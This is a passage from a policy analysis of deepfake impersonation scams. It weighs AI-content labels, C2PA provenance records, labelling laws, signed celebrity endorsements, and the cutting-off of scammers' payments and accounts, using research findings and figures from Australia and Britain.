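| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About 33% | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some content from Meta; apparently did not read C2PA |

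LinkedIn's and Pinterest's 67% is about what we would expect if three companies' tools had each supplied a third of the material and each platform could read the marks of two. LinkedIn could presumably have labelled nearly everything by checking one more data field. That supports the view of Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, that platforms have the skill to label this material but have not made it a priority.

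The two audits used different mixtures of tools, so the rise from 33% may overstate the improvement. The audits also make labels look more effective against impersonators than they are, because all the tools in the second audit came from companies that had promised to help identify AI content, and an impersonator can use other tools. Both audits tested posts, and platforms may treat paid ads differently.

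Provenance records are even rarer on news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports on software that collects images from these sites and checks them for records. On 1 July 2026 it found records in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), up from 0.09% in May. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or news outlet had signed any. Thirteen records were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, probably because the website's delivery system had compressed it.

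Some publishers may sign their pictures, only for the provenance record to be lost before the pictures reach readers. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that participants at an event in June found the standard hard to implement, partly because it affects every step between the camera and the reader. Rubinlake cites a test from the same month in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. Even LinkedIn displays a small icon on images with a valid record but deletes the record from the copy it shows, so users can't check it themselves.

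At these rates, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose half of the pictures in a collection are fakes without records, and 0.22% of the genuine ones have records. The probability that a picture without a record is fake is then 50.06%, compared with 50% for any picture in the collection. If 90% of the genuine pictures had records, it would be 91%.

### Who has to mark AI content?

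Several governments now require marks. The EU, California, India and China assign the work differently:

| Place | Who must mark | Who must preserve or display the marks | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI toolmakers add machine-readable marks; professional users disclose deepfakes | Article 50 gives platforms no separate duty | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from tools already on the market |
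| California | Makers of AI tools with more than a million monthly users | Large platforms show provenance data and don't knowingly delete it | 2 August 2026 for toolmakers; 1 January 2027 for platforms |
| India | Services that let users make realistic AI content | Large social platforms ask uploaders about AI, check their answers and show a label | 20 February 2026 |
| China | AI services add visible and hidden labels | Platforms look for hidden labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-made | 1 September 2025 |

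The EU's duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which the EU amended in June 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026), the only extension under Article 50 gave AI tools already on the market four more months to start marking their output. That extension has now ended, though the amendments postponed other parts of the Act by much longer. Content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though the European Commission recommends adding one where possible. The Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. The code recommends combining a watermark with attached data, so that one may survive if the other is lost.

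California's legislature delayed its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. The Act's rule for platforms most directly addresses the failures Indicator found, because it will require platforms such as Instagram to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The law covers images, video and sound, but not text. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must also let buyers add a provenance record to what they capture.

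India's rules are part of the same February 2026 amendments that shortened its removal deadlines. They also bar platforms from letting users remove the required marks. A scammer can lie when a platform asks whether an upload is AI-made, so how useful the question is depends on the platform's own checks.

China requires platforms to warn users about suspected AI content even if it has no hidden label and the uploader hasn't declared it. Like India's requirement to check uploaders' declarations, this rule covers content from tools that add no mark. But the platform then has to rely on software that guesses from the content itself whether AI made it, which leads to false alarms.

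These laws mainly affect companies that would rather comply than pay a fine. A fraudster who is already stealing money is unlikely to worry about a duty to disclose a deepfake. A California rule that starts in January 2027 could have more effect, since it forbids websites from knowingly offering downloadable AI systems that don't add the required marks. This would make such tools harder to find, except for people who have already downloaded one or who use a website outside California's reach.

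### What marks cost an impersonator

Suppose unmarked tools became so scarce that an impersonator had to pay $5 for a fake video instead of $1. The restart cost, F, would rise from $31 to $35, and the break-even lifetime of an ad earning $50 an hour would rise from 37 to 42 minutes. Neither figure would change if free unmarked tools remained available.

Labels could also reduce the hourly margin, m. Suppose a label led a quarter of an ad's victims to keep their money, so the ad took in $60 an hour instead of $80. After $30 an hour for ad space, m would be $30, and the ad would need 62 minutes to break even. But the impersonator could avoid the label by switching to an unmarked tool, which would be worthwhile if the switch cost less than the $20 an hour it saved.

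A platform could go further and reject any ad in which a marked AI image shows a real person. This would stop careless impersonators and save the platform some reviewing. But it would also block brands that had used AI with the person's permission, and it would miss fakes made with tools that don't add marks. Penalising people for having a mark also gives them a reason to remove it.

A rule that penalises people for lacking a mark is harder to avoid. Ibrahim proposes this for organisations that use AI to make decisions from images, such as insurers assessing a damaged car. His employer would profit from such a rule, but his reasoning is sound. An insurer can refuse to consider a photo unless the customer takes it with an approved app, and this works even though most other photos are unsigned.

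An ad platform is in much the same position, because it can set conditions for every ad it accepts. Requiring signatures for ordinary posts would be far harder, since users upload so many old photos, screenshots and pictures from other people.

### A signature from the person in the ad

Under one possible rule, an ad that shows a public figure couldn't run until that person had signed it. Wolf would register a key with Meta. A company that wanted his endorsement would send him the finished ad, and he would sign its hash together with the advertiser's name and an expiry date. If the company later changed his words, the hash would no longer match. If Meta's software recognised Wolf in an ad without a valid signature, Meta wouldn't run it.

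C2PA doesn't currently provide this signature. The tool signs the record, and the additional identity certificates are for the creator or publisher. A platform could build its own system with an "approve" button in the person's account. Meta's partnership ads, in which creators let a brand advertise with their account name, work somewhat similarly, but they don't stop a fraudster from using the creator's face in an ordinary ad.

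Google has the closest existing rule. Rijo reports that since March 2024 it has barred ads that falsely imply a public figure's endorsement to get people's money or information. Advertisers need documented permission to use such a person's name, image or voice to suggest endorsement. But a document is easier to forge than a digital signature, and somebody has to read it, whereas software can check a signature at almost no cost before the ad runs.

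That would reduce the removal cost, k, in the hardest cases. Finding out whether a creator agreed to an ad could take an hour of emails, which cost $20 in the earlier example. With signatures, the creator answers that question once, before anyone sees the ad.

The rule would still depend on face matching to identify who is in the ad. Its main advantage is that it would make it practical for the platform to check every ad. Meta checks only ads that already look suspicious. If it checked all of them, it would also find many genuine endorsements and have to investigate each one. With signatures, the genuine ones would pass automatically.

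Suppose Meta suspects a quarter of the fake ads and recognises the face in 90% of those, and each blocked attempt costs the impersonator a $31 account and video. Meta would then block 22.5% of attempts, and an ad that got through would have to stay up for 48 minutes to break even. If Meta checked every ad, it would block 90% of attempts, and the break-even time would rise to 6.2 hours. Most of this increase would disappear if Meta rejected the ad but let the impersonator keep the account.

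Impersonators would look for ways around the rule. They could use faces the software doesn't have on file, write "recommended by Martin Wolf" without showing him, or hijack the account that approves the ads. That account would be far more useful to them than an ordinary one because every fake signed with it would look genuine, so the platform should ask for a second confirmation before accepting a new advertiser.

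Face matching would also make mistakes. Meta now protects more than 500,000 public figures, according to Rijo. If the software wrongly matched two people once in a million comparisons, as in the earlier example, an ad with an unknown model would match at least one of those public figures 39% of the time. The advertiser would then need a signature from somebody who isn't in the ad. Better software would make these false matches rarer, but the platform would still need a quick way for the advertiser to show who the model is.

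The rule would also need exceptions. If every ad with a politician's face required the politician's signature, politicians could veto ads that criticise them. News organisations and film distributors also have good reasons to show people who haven't signed anything. The rule would be easier to defend if it covered only ads that imply an endorsement, perhaps starting with ads for investments and health products. But software would then have to recognise implied endorsements, and fraudsters would disguise their ads as news or satire.

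### Privacy and exclusion

A signature can identify people who need to remain anonymous. Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary film-maker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. The record in the file could reveal who she is, even though she never used AI. WITNESS raises this concern although it generally supports transparency rules for AI.

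The C2PA standard is optional and lets people remove sensitive details. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products may override these protections, and notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. The film-maker in the scenario had little choice about using the software because her distributors required it.

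IPTC recommends that news organisations delete a file's existing provenance record before publication and sign the file themselves, which lets a newspaper vouch for a video without naming its source. IPTC also quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, who says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." The method works only if the source trusts the newspaper, since the original record may still reach the newsroom.

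The exclusion problem grows as provenance records become more common. IPTC hopes that people will eventually take missing C2PA data as a sign that content might not be trustworthy. World Privacy Forum warns that this can count against content whose creator had a good reason not to add a record. A certificate costing $1,000 a year is trivial for the BBC but might be too expensive for a small newspaper in Chad. If platforms gave less reach to unsigned pictures today, they would penalise more than 99% of the images in IPTC's crawl, and most of the rest came from AI and design tools.

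Both objections are weaker against signatures for celebrity ads. The person in the ad is already public, and their signature can stay between them and the platform. A commercial advertiser that has paid for an endorsement can wait for the endorser to press a button. But the rule would leave out people like the eye surgeon Divya Perumal unless they could register too. If the platform let anyone register, it would mistakenly delay more honest ads. It could limit those mistakes by comparing a local doctor's face only with health ads aimed at the country where the doctor works.

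## Does cutting off payments and accounts work better than removing content?

Even an ad that gets past every check earns nothing until a victim pays, and the impersonator needs somewhere to receive the money, such as a bank account, a merchant's card account or a cryptocurrency wallet. An impersonator who can replace a video for $1 may need weeks to replace a card account. Cutting off payments could therefore work where removing content fails, but only if the impersonator has few other ways to get paid.

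### Tracing spam to three banks

The best evidence for cutting off payments and accounts is old and comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied which part of the spam business was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites behind them. They then placed over 100 orders for drugs, herbal products, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software.

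One email advertising Viagra came from a network of hijacked computers. Its link led to a site with a Russian address and a server in Brazil, and the payment page ran on a computer in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from India.

The researchers could identify the seller's bank for 76 purchases. Only 13 banks handled these purchases, and three of those banks served the sellers of more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

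The sellers also relied heavily on a few other companies. One Russian registrar had supplied almost 40% of the advertised web addresses. But a seller could buy a new address for under $1 and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. Levchenko and colleagues found nobody who would provide a new card account in less than five days, and few banks wanted such customers. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

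One proposal is for American banks to refuse certain card payments to any bank on a list of banks that serve spammers. A few test purchases could update the list faster than a seller could open a new account. But the rule would also block those payments to honest online pharmacies that used a listed bank.

### What happened when sellers lost their card accounts

Visa and the owners of copied brands instead targeted sellers' accounts one at a time. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit and complain to Visa, which traced the seller's bank and could fine the bank. The account usually disappeared within 30 days. This worked across borders because a bank in Azerbaijan or Mauritius needed Visa's network, regardless of whether local police pursued sellers of counterfeit software.

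McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. Over two years they made 429 purchases from 40 sales operations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. The table shows what happened after a seller stopped using a card account:

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
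|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but overall they hardly increased the share that stopped taking cards. Software was the exception. No later purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 software accounts that had complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that had none. For drugs, the share that stopped taking cards was slightly lower with complaints than without.

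The numbers are small, but messages on the sellers' forums also suggest the difference is real. One participant wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign did better because it pursued every seller and every replacement account.

Changing banks was also expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's income for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and the seller could lose all of it when the account closed. Suppose a shop takes $10,000 a day and keeps a fifth as profit. If its bank closes the account after 30 days and keeps the money it held back, the shop loses $30,000 of its $60,000 profit. If the shop then needs two weeks to find another bank, it has made $30,000 in 44 days instead of $88,000.

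In the break-even model, the restart cost includes the lost money and the cost of a new account. F. McCoy and colleagues say sellers often stood to lose more than $1 million, while a new web address cost them a few dollars and took a few minutes to set up.

### How sellers got around it

Each complaint required a test purchase, so sellers tried to spot the testers. Some phoned new customers, and others demanded a photo ID or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. One marketer said only about 10% of his orders were going through after a drug seller introduced an ID check. The complaints reduced the hourly margin, m, even for sellers who kept their accounts.

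Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about them. Many drug sellers disguised what they sold. Close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but nearly 70% carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics, in the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

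The same method could work against some impersonators. Anyone could order the useless cream that Beth Holland bought after seeing a deepfake of her doctor, and the payment would lead to the seller's bank. But the complaints in *Priceless* were based on trademarks, so the card networks would also have to act on complaints from doctors whose faces sellers had used without permission.

### Where the money goes now

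The counterfeiters' customers were used to paying by card. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin without success after losing their accounts, but today cryptocurrency is a major way scammers get paid.

The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) breaks down, by payment method, the losses that Australians reported in 2025 to Scamwatch, the government's scam reporting service. Cryptocurrency accounted for A$121.3 million (36%) and overtook bank transfers, which accounted for A$118.1 million. Credit cards accounted for A$9.1 million (less than 3%). Scamwatch receives reports of only about an eighth of the scam losses reported in Australia, so the overall shares may differ.

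About 8,000 reports still involved cards, at an average of roughly A$1,100 each, while the average cryptocurrency payment was about A$30,000. Closing card accounts therefore remains useful against fake shops and miracle creams, but it would do little about investment scams like those that used Martin Wolf's face.

Newer payment routes also lack the features that made card accounts valuable. A cryptocurrency wallet costs nothing to create, and nobody can reverse a payment to it. Australian investigators disrupted more than 800 wallets used in job scams, but an owner could replace a wallet for free unless investigators had frozen money in it. Bank transfers can arrive within seconds, and a money mule can send them on just as fast. The mule's bank doesn't hold back a tenth of the money for six months, as can happen with a card account.

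Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can still intervene. Many victims have to move money from a bank to an exchange before they can send it to a scammer, and either company can question the payment.

### Stopping the payment itself

Blocking payments can reduce an impersonator's profit faster than blocking ads. Take the earlier ad that earns $80 an hour from victims, spends $30 an hour on ad space and has a restart cost of $31. If banks stop some of the payments, the ad still costs just as much to run:

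| Additional payments stopped | Hourly margin (m) | Break-even lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 37 minutes |
| 25% | $30 | 62 minutes |
| 50% | $10 | 3.1 hours |
| 62.5% | $0 | Never breaks even |

By comparison, blocking half of the ads at review would raise the break-even lifetime to only 74 minutes, even if the impersonator lost an account with each blocked attempt.

Australian banks may already be detecting a large share of scam payments. They use a network that compares information about the sending and receiving accounts before money moves. In Finextra's *Australian scam sharing network makes inroads into financial crime*, an executive at BioCatch, the company behind the network, says it finds the recipient's profile for more than 70% of payments. Among those, it detects more than 70% of the payments in which someone has tricked the customer. These figures imply that the network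 detects about half of all such payments, if it finds scammers' profiles as often as other people's. But the figures come from the vendor, and some detected payments may still go through because customers can ignore the warning.

Australian banks are also introducing a check that compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Someone who thinks they are paying the tax office would get a warning if the account belonged to a student. An impersonator can avoid the warning by registering a company with a suitable name, or by telling the victim to expect a mismatch. In 2025, Australia's financial regulator wound up 95 companies, many of which it linked to online investment and romance scams.

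**Delays.** Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A hold helps only if the victim learns something in the meantime. The National Anti-Scam Centre describes how Lisa planned to send US$500 to a man she had met online but didn't know how to make an overseas transfer. While she was finding out, she told a friend, who was suspicious, and she never sent the money. A required delay on the first payment to any recipient could give other people the same chance. It would help less if the scammer had told the victim to expect the delay and lie to the bank. There seems to be no public estimate of how many people change their minds during a hold.

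Australia has set a A$5,000 limit on deposits at cryptocurrency ATMs, which turn cash into cryptocurrency. The country had about 20 of these machines in 2019 and has more than 2,000 now. AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, estimates that 85% of the heaviest users were either coerced by scammers or moving criminal money. Tasmanian police found that the state's 15 largest users were all scam victims.

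Those 15 people had lost A$2.5 million, but only about A$900,000 through the machines. Even a total ban on the machines would not have prevented the other A$1.6 million in losses. The A$900,000 averages A$60,000 each, which a determined scammer could still get a victim to deposit in 12 visits under the limit unless the operator intervened. AUSTRAC has seen operators identify victims earlier since it imposed the limit and other conditions, but it gives no figure for the effect on losses.

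### When banks report scams to platforms

A bank often learns about a scam before the platform that showed the ad does, because a customer has complained about losing money. Mi3's *Meta and AFCX team up to pilot scam reporting channel* (2024) describes how Australian banks can pass this information to Meta through the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange (AFCX), an intelligence-sharing body that the main banks set up. Between April and October 2024, Meta received 102 reports and took down about 8,000 ads with fake celebrity endorsements, according to Reuters' *Meta, Australian banks tout progress on taking down 'celeb bait' scam ads* (2024).

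Meta (2024) extended the arrangement to Britain, starting with NatWest and Metro Bank. In a six-month pilot, 185 web addresses from the banks led Meta to remove about 20,000 accounts, according to Stop Scams UK's *Meta and Stop Scams members announce FIRE expansion*.

That is about 78 ads per report in Australia and 108 accounts per address in Britain. One good report can therefore greatly reduce k, the cost of removing each fake. It may also raise F by removing an impersonator's spare accounts. At the prices given earlier, replacing 108 ordinary Facebook accounts would cost under €10, but replacing 108 accounts ready to place ads could cost about €1,600.

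The bank's report usually comes too late to help the first victim. Neither pilot's effect on losses seems to have been published. NatWest and Metro Bank joined before other British banks, so a reasonable test would be to compare their customers' losses from Meta scams with those at banks that hadn't yet joined.

Banks can also warn each other. In June 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit clarified what fraud data banks may share (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). A banking lobby group welcomed this but wants Congress to put the protection for sharing data into law.

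### Account sellers and scam compounds

Removing fake accounts before impersonators buy them can raise costs (F) for many impersonators at once. In the early 2010s, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts and used them to train software that recognised the sellers' other accounts. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts. Right afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts arrived suspended, so the price of a working one rose from about four cents to 42 cents. Two weeks later, only 50% arrived suspended, and that price had fallen to about eight cents.

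Police can also target the phone numbers behind new accounts. In October 2025, Latvian police and their partners shut down a service that rented out numbers for verification codes, seizing about 1,200 devices that ran 40,000 SIM cards. Europol, the EU's police agency, said customers had used it to create more than 49 million accounts. Cambridge researchers track the price of codes, and their index could show whether the raid made new accounts more expensive, and for how long.

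Scam compounds, where criminal groups house large numbers of workers who deceive people online, are harder to replace than accounts. In March 2026, Meta and police from 11 countries acted against compounds in Southeast Asia. Thai police arrested 21 suspects and Meta closed more than 150,000 accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026).

Meta says it removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, so 150,000 is about five days' worth. Replacing them at nine cents each would cost €13,500. The arrests could matter much more if they removed managers or trained staff. But a compound can reopen across a border, and neither ThaiCERT nor Meta reports whether victims lost less money after the operation.

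### Have losses fallen?

Australia has tried most of these measures. Its combined reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, but rose 7.8% in 2025. Losses to investment scams, the kind most often advertised with fake celebrities, fell another 11% that year. The fall is encouraging, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much of it came from action on payments.

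Some scammers also seem to switch channels when one is blocked. Reported losses to Scamwatch from scams that began with a phone call fell by about A$35 million in 2025, after telecoms companies had blocked hundreds of millions of scam calls. Losses from scams that began online rose by A$28 million. Some phone scammers may have moved online, or different criminals may have become more successful there.

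The National Anti-Scam Centre credits its removal of scam websites with preventing A$89.4 million in losses. It calculated this from the average loss per reported web address, so each removed site counts as a saving even if the scammer opened another the next day.

Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses in Britain from transfers that victims authorised rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. The industry says it stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud. But the £1.68 billion it stopped is 70% of the total only if the total excludes these authorised transfers, so the figure is little help in judging how well banks stop scams that use fake endorsements.

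Which? points to sharp increases in fraud through transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank, which Britain's refund rule doesn't cover. Fraudsters may have moved to these payments because banks had less reason to stop them. But international losses were already rising before the rule began in late 2024. They almost doubled from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*.

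American figures are even harder to interpret because only 13% of scams reach federal agencies, according to *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses* (Pape, 2026). If that share rose to 15%, the official count would rise by about 15% even if the number of victims stayed the same. Banks and payment apps have better data.

### Honest customers

Scams make up a tiny share of payments, so even an accurate system interrupts many honest ones. The Australian network analysed more than 180 million payments in three months and found A$60 million of attempted fraud. If the average attempt was A$5,000, that is 12,000 scam payments. A system that wrongly flagged one honest payment in 1,000 would hold up about 180,000, or 15 for every scam. A short delay and a phone call might be acceptable at that rate, but closing the customers' accounts would not be.

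Payment companies can also cut off people who have broken no law. After card companies stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, Rainey Reitman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that critics could shut down controversial websites by pressuring payment providers (Boise State Public Radio, 2013). A website can move to another host, but it has few alternatives to Visa and Mastercard, which is why payment blocks work and why a wrongful one is especially harmful. Account holders therefore need a reason for any closure and a quick way to appeal.

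### Impersonators who don't ask for money

Cutting off payments doesn't work against impersonators who aren't collecting money, such as political impersonators or a student who posts a fake nude of a classmate.

But someone may still be selling them the tools. In May 2025 Civitai, an AI image site where users had offered rewards for deepfakes, banned models made to reproduce real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, as with California's rule on unmarked tools.

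A journal that uses false papers to attract paying authors depends on their payments, so a card company could cut off that income by closing the journal's account. But somebody would first have to convince the card company that the journal was using researchers' names without permission, and authors who got the publication they wanted have little reason to complain.
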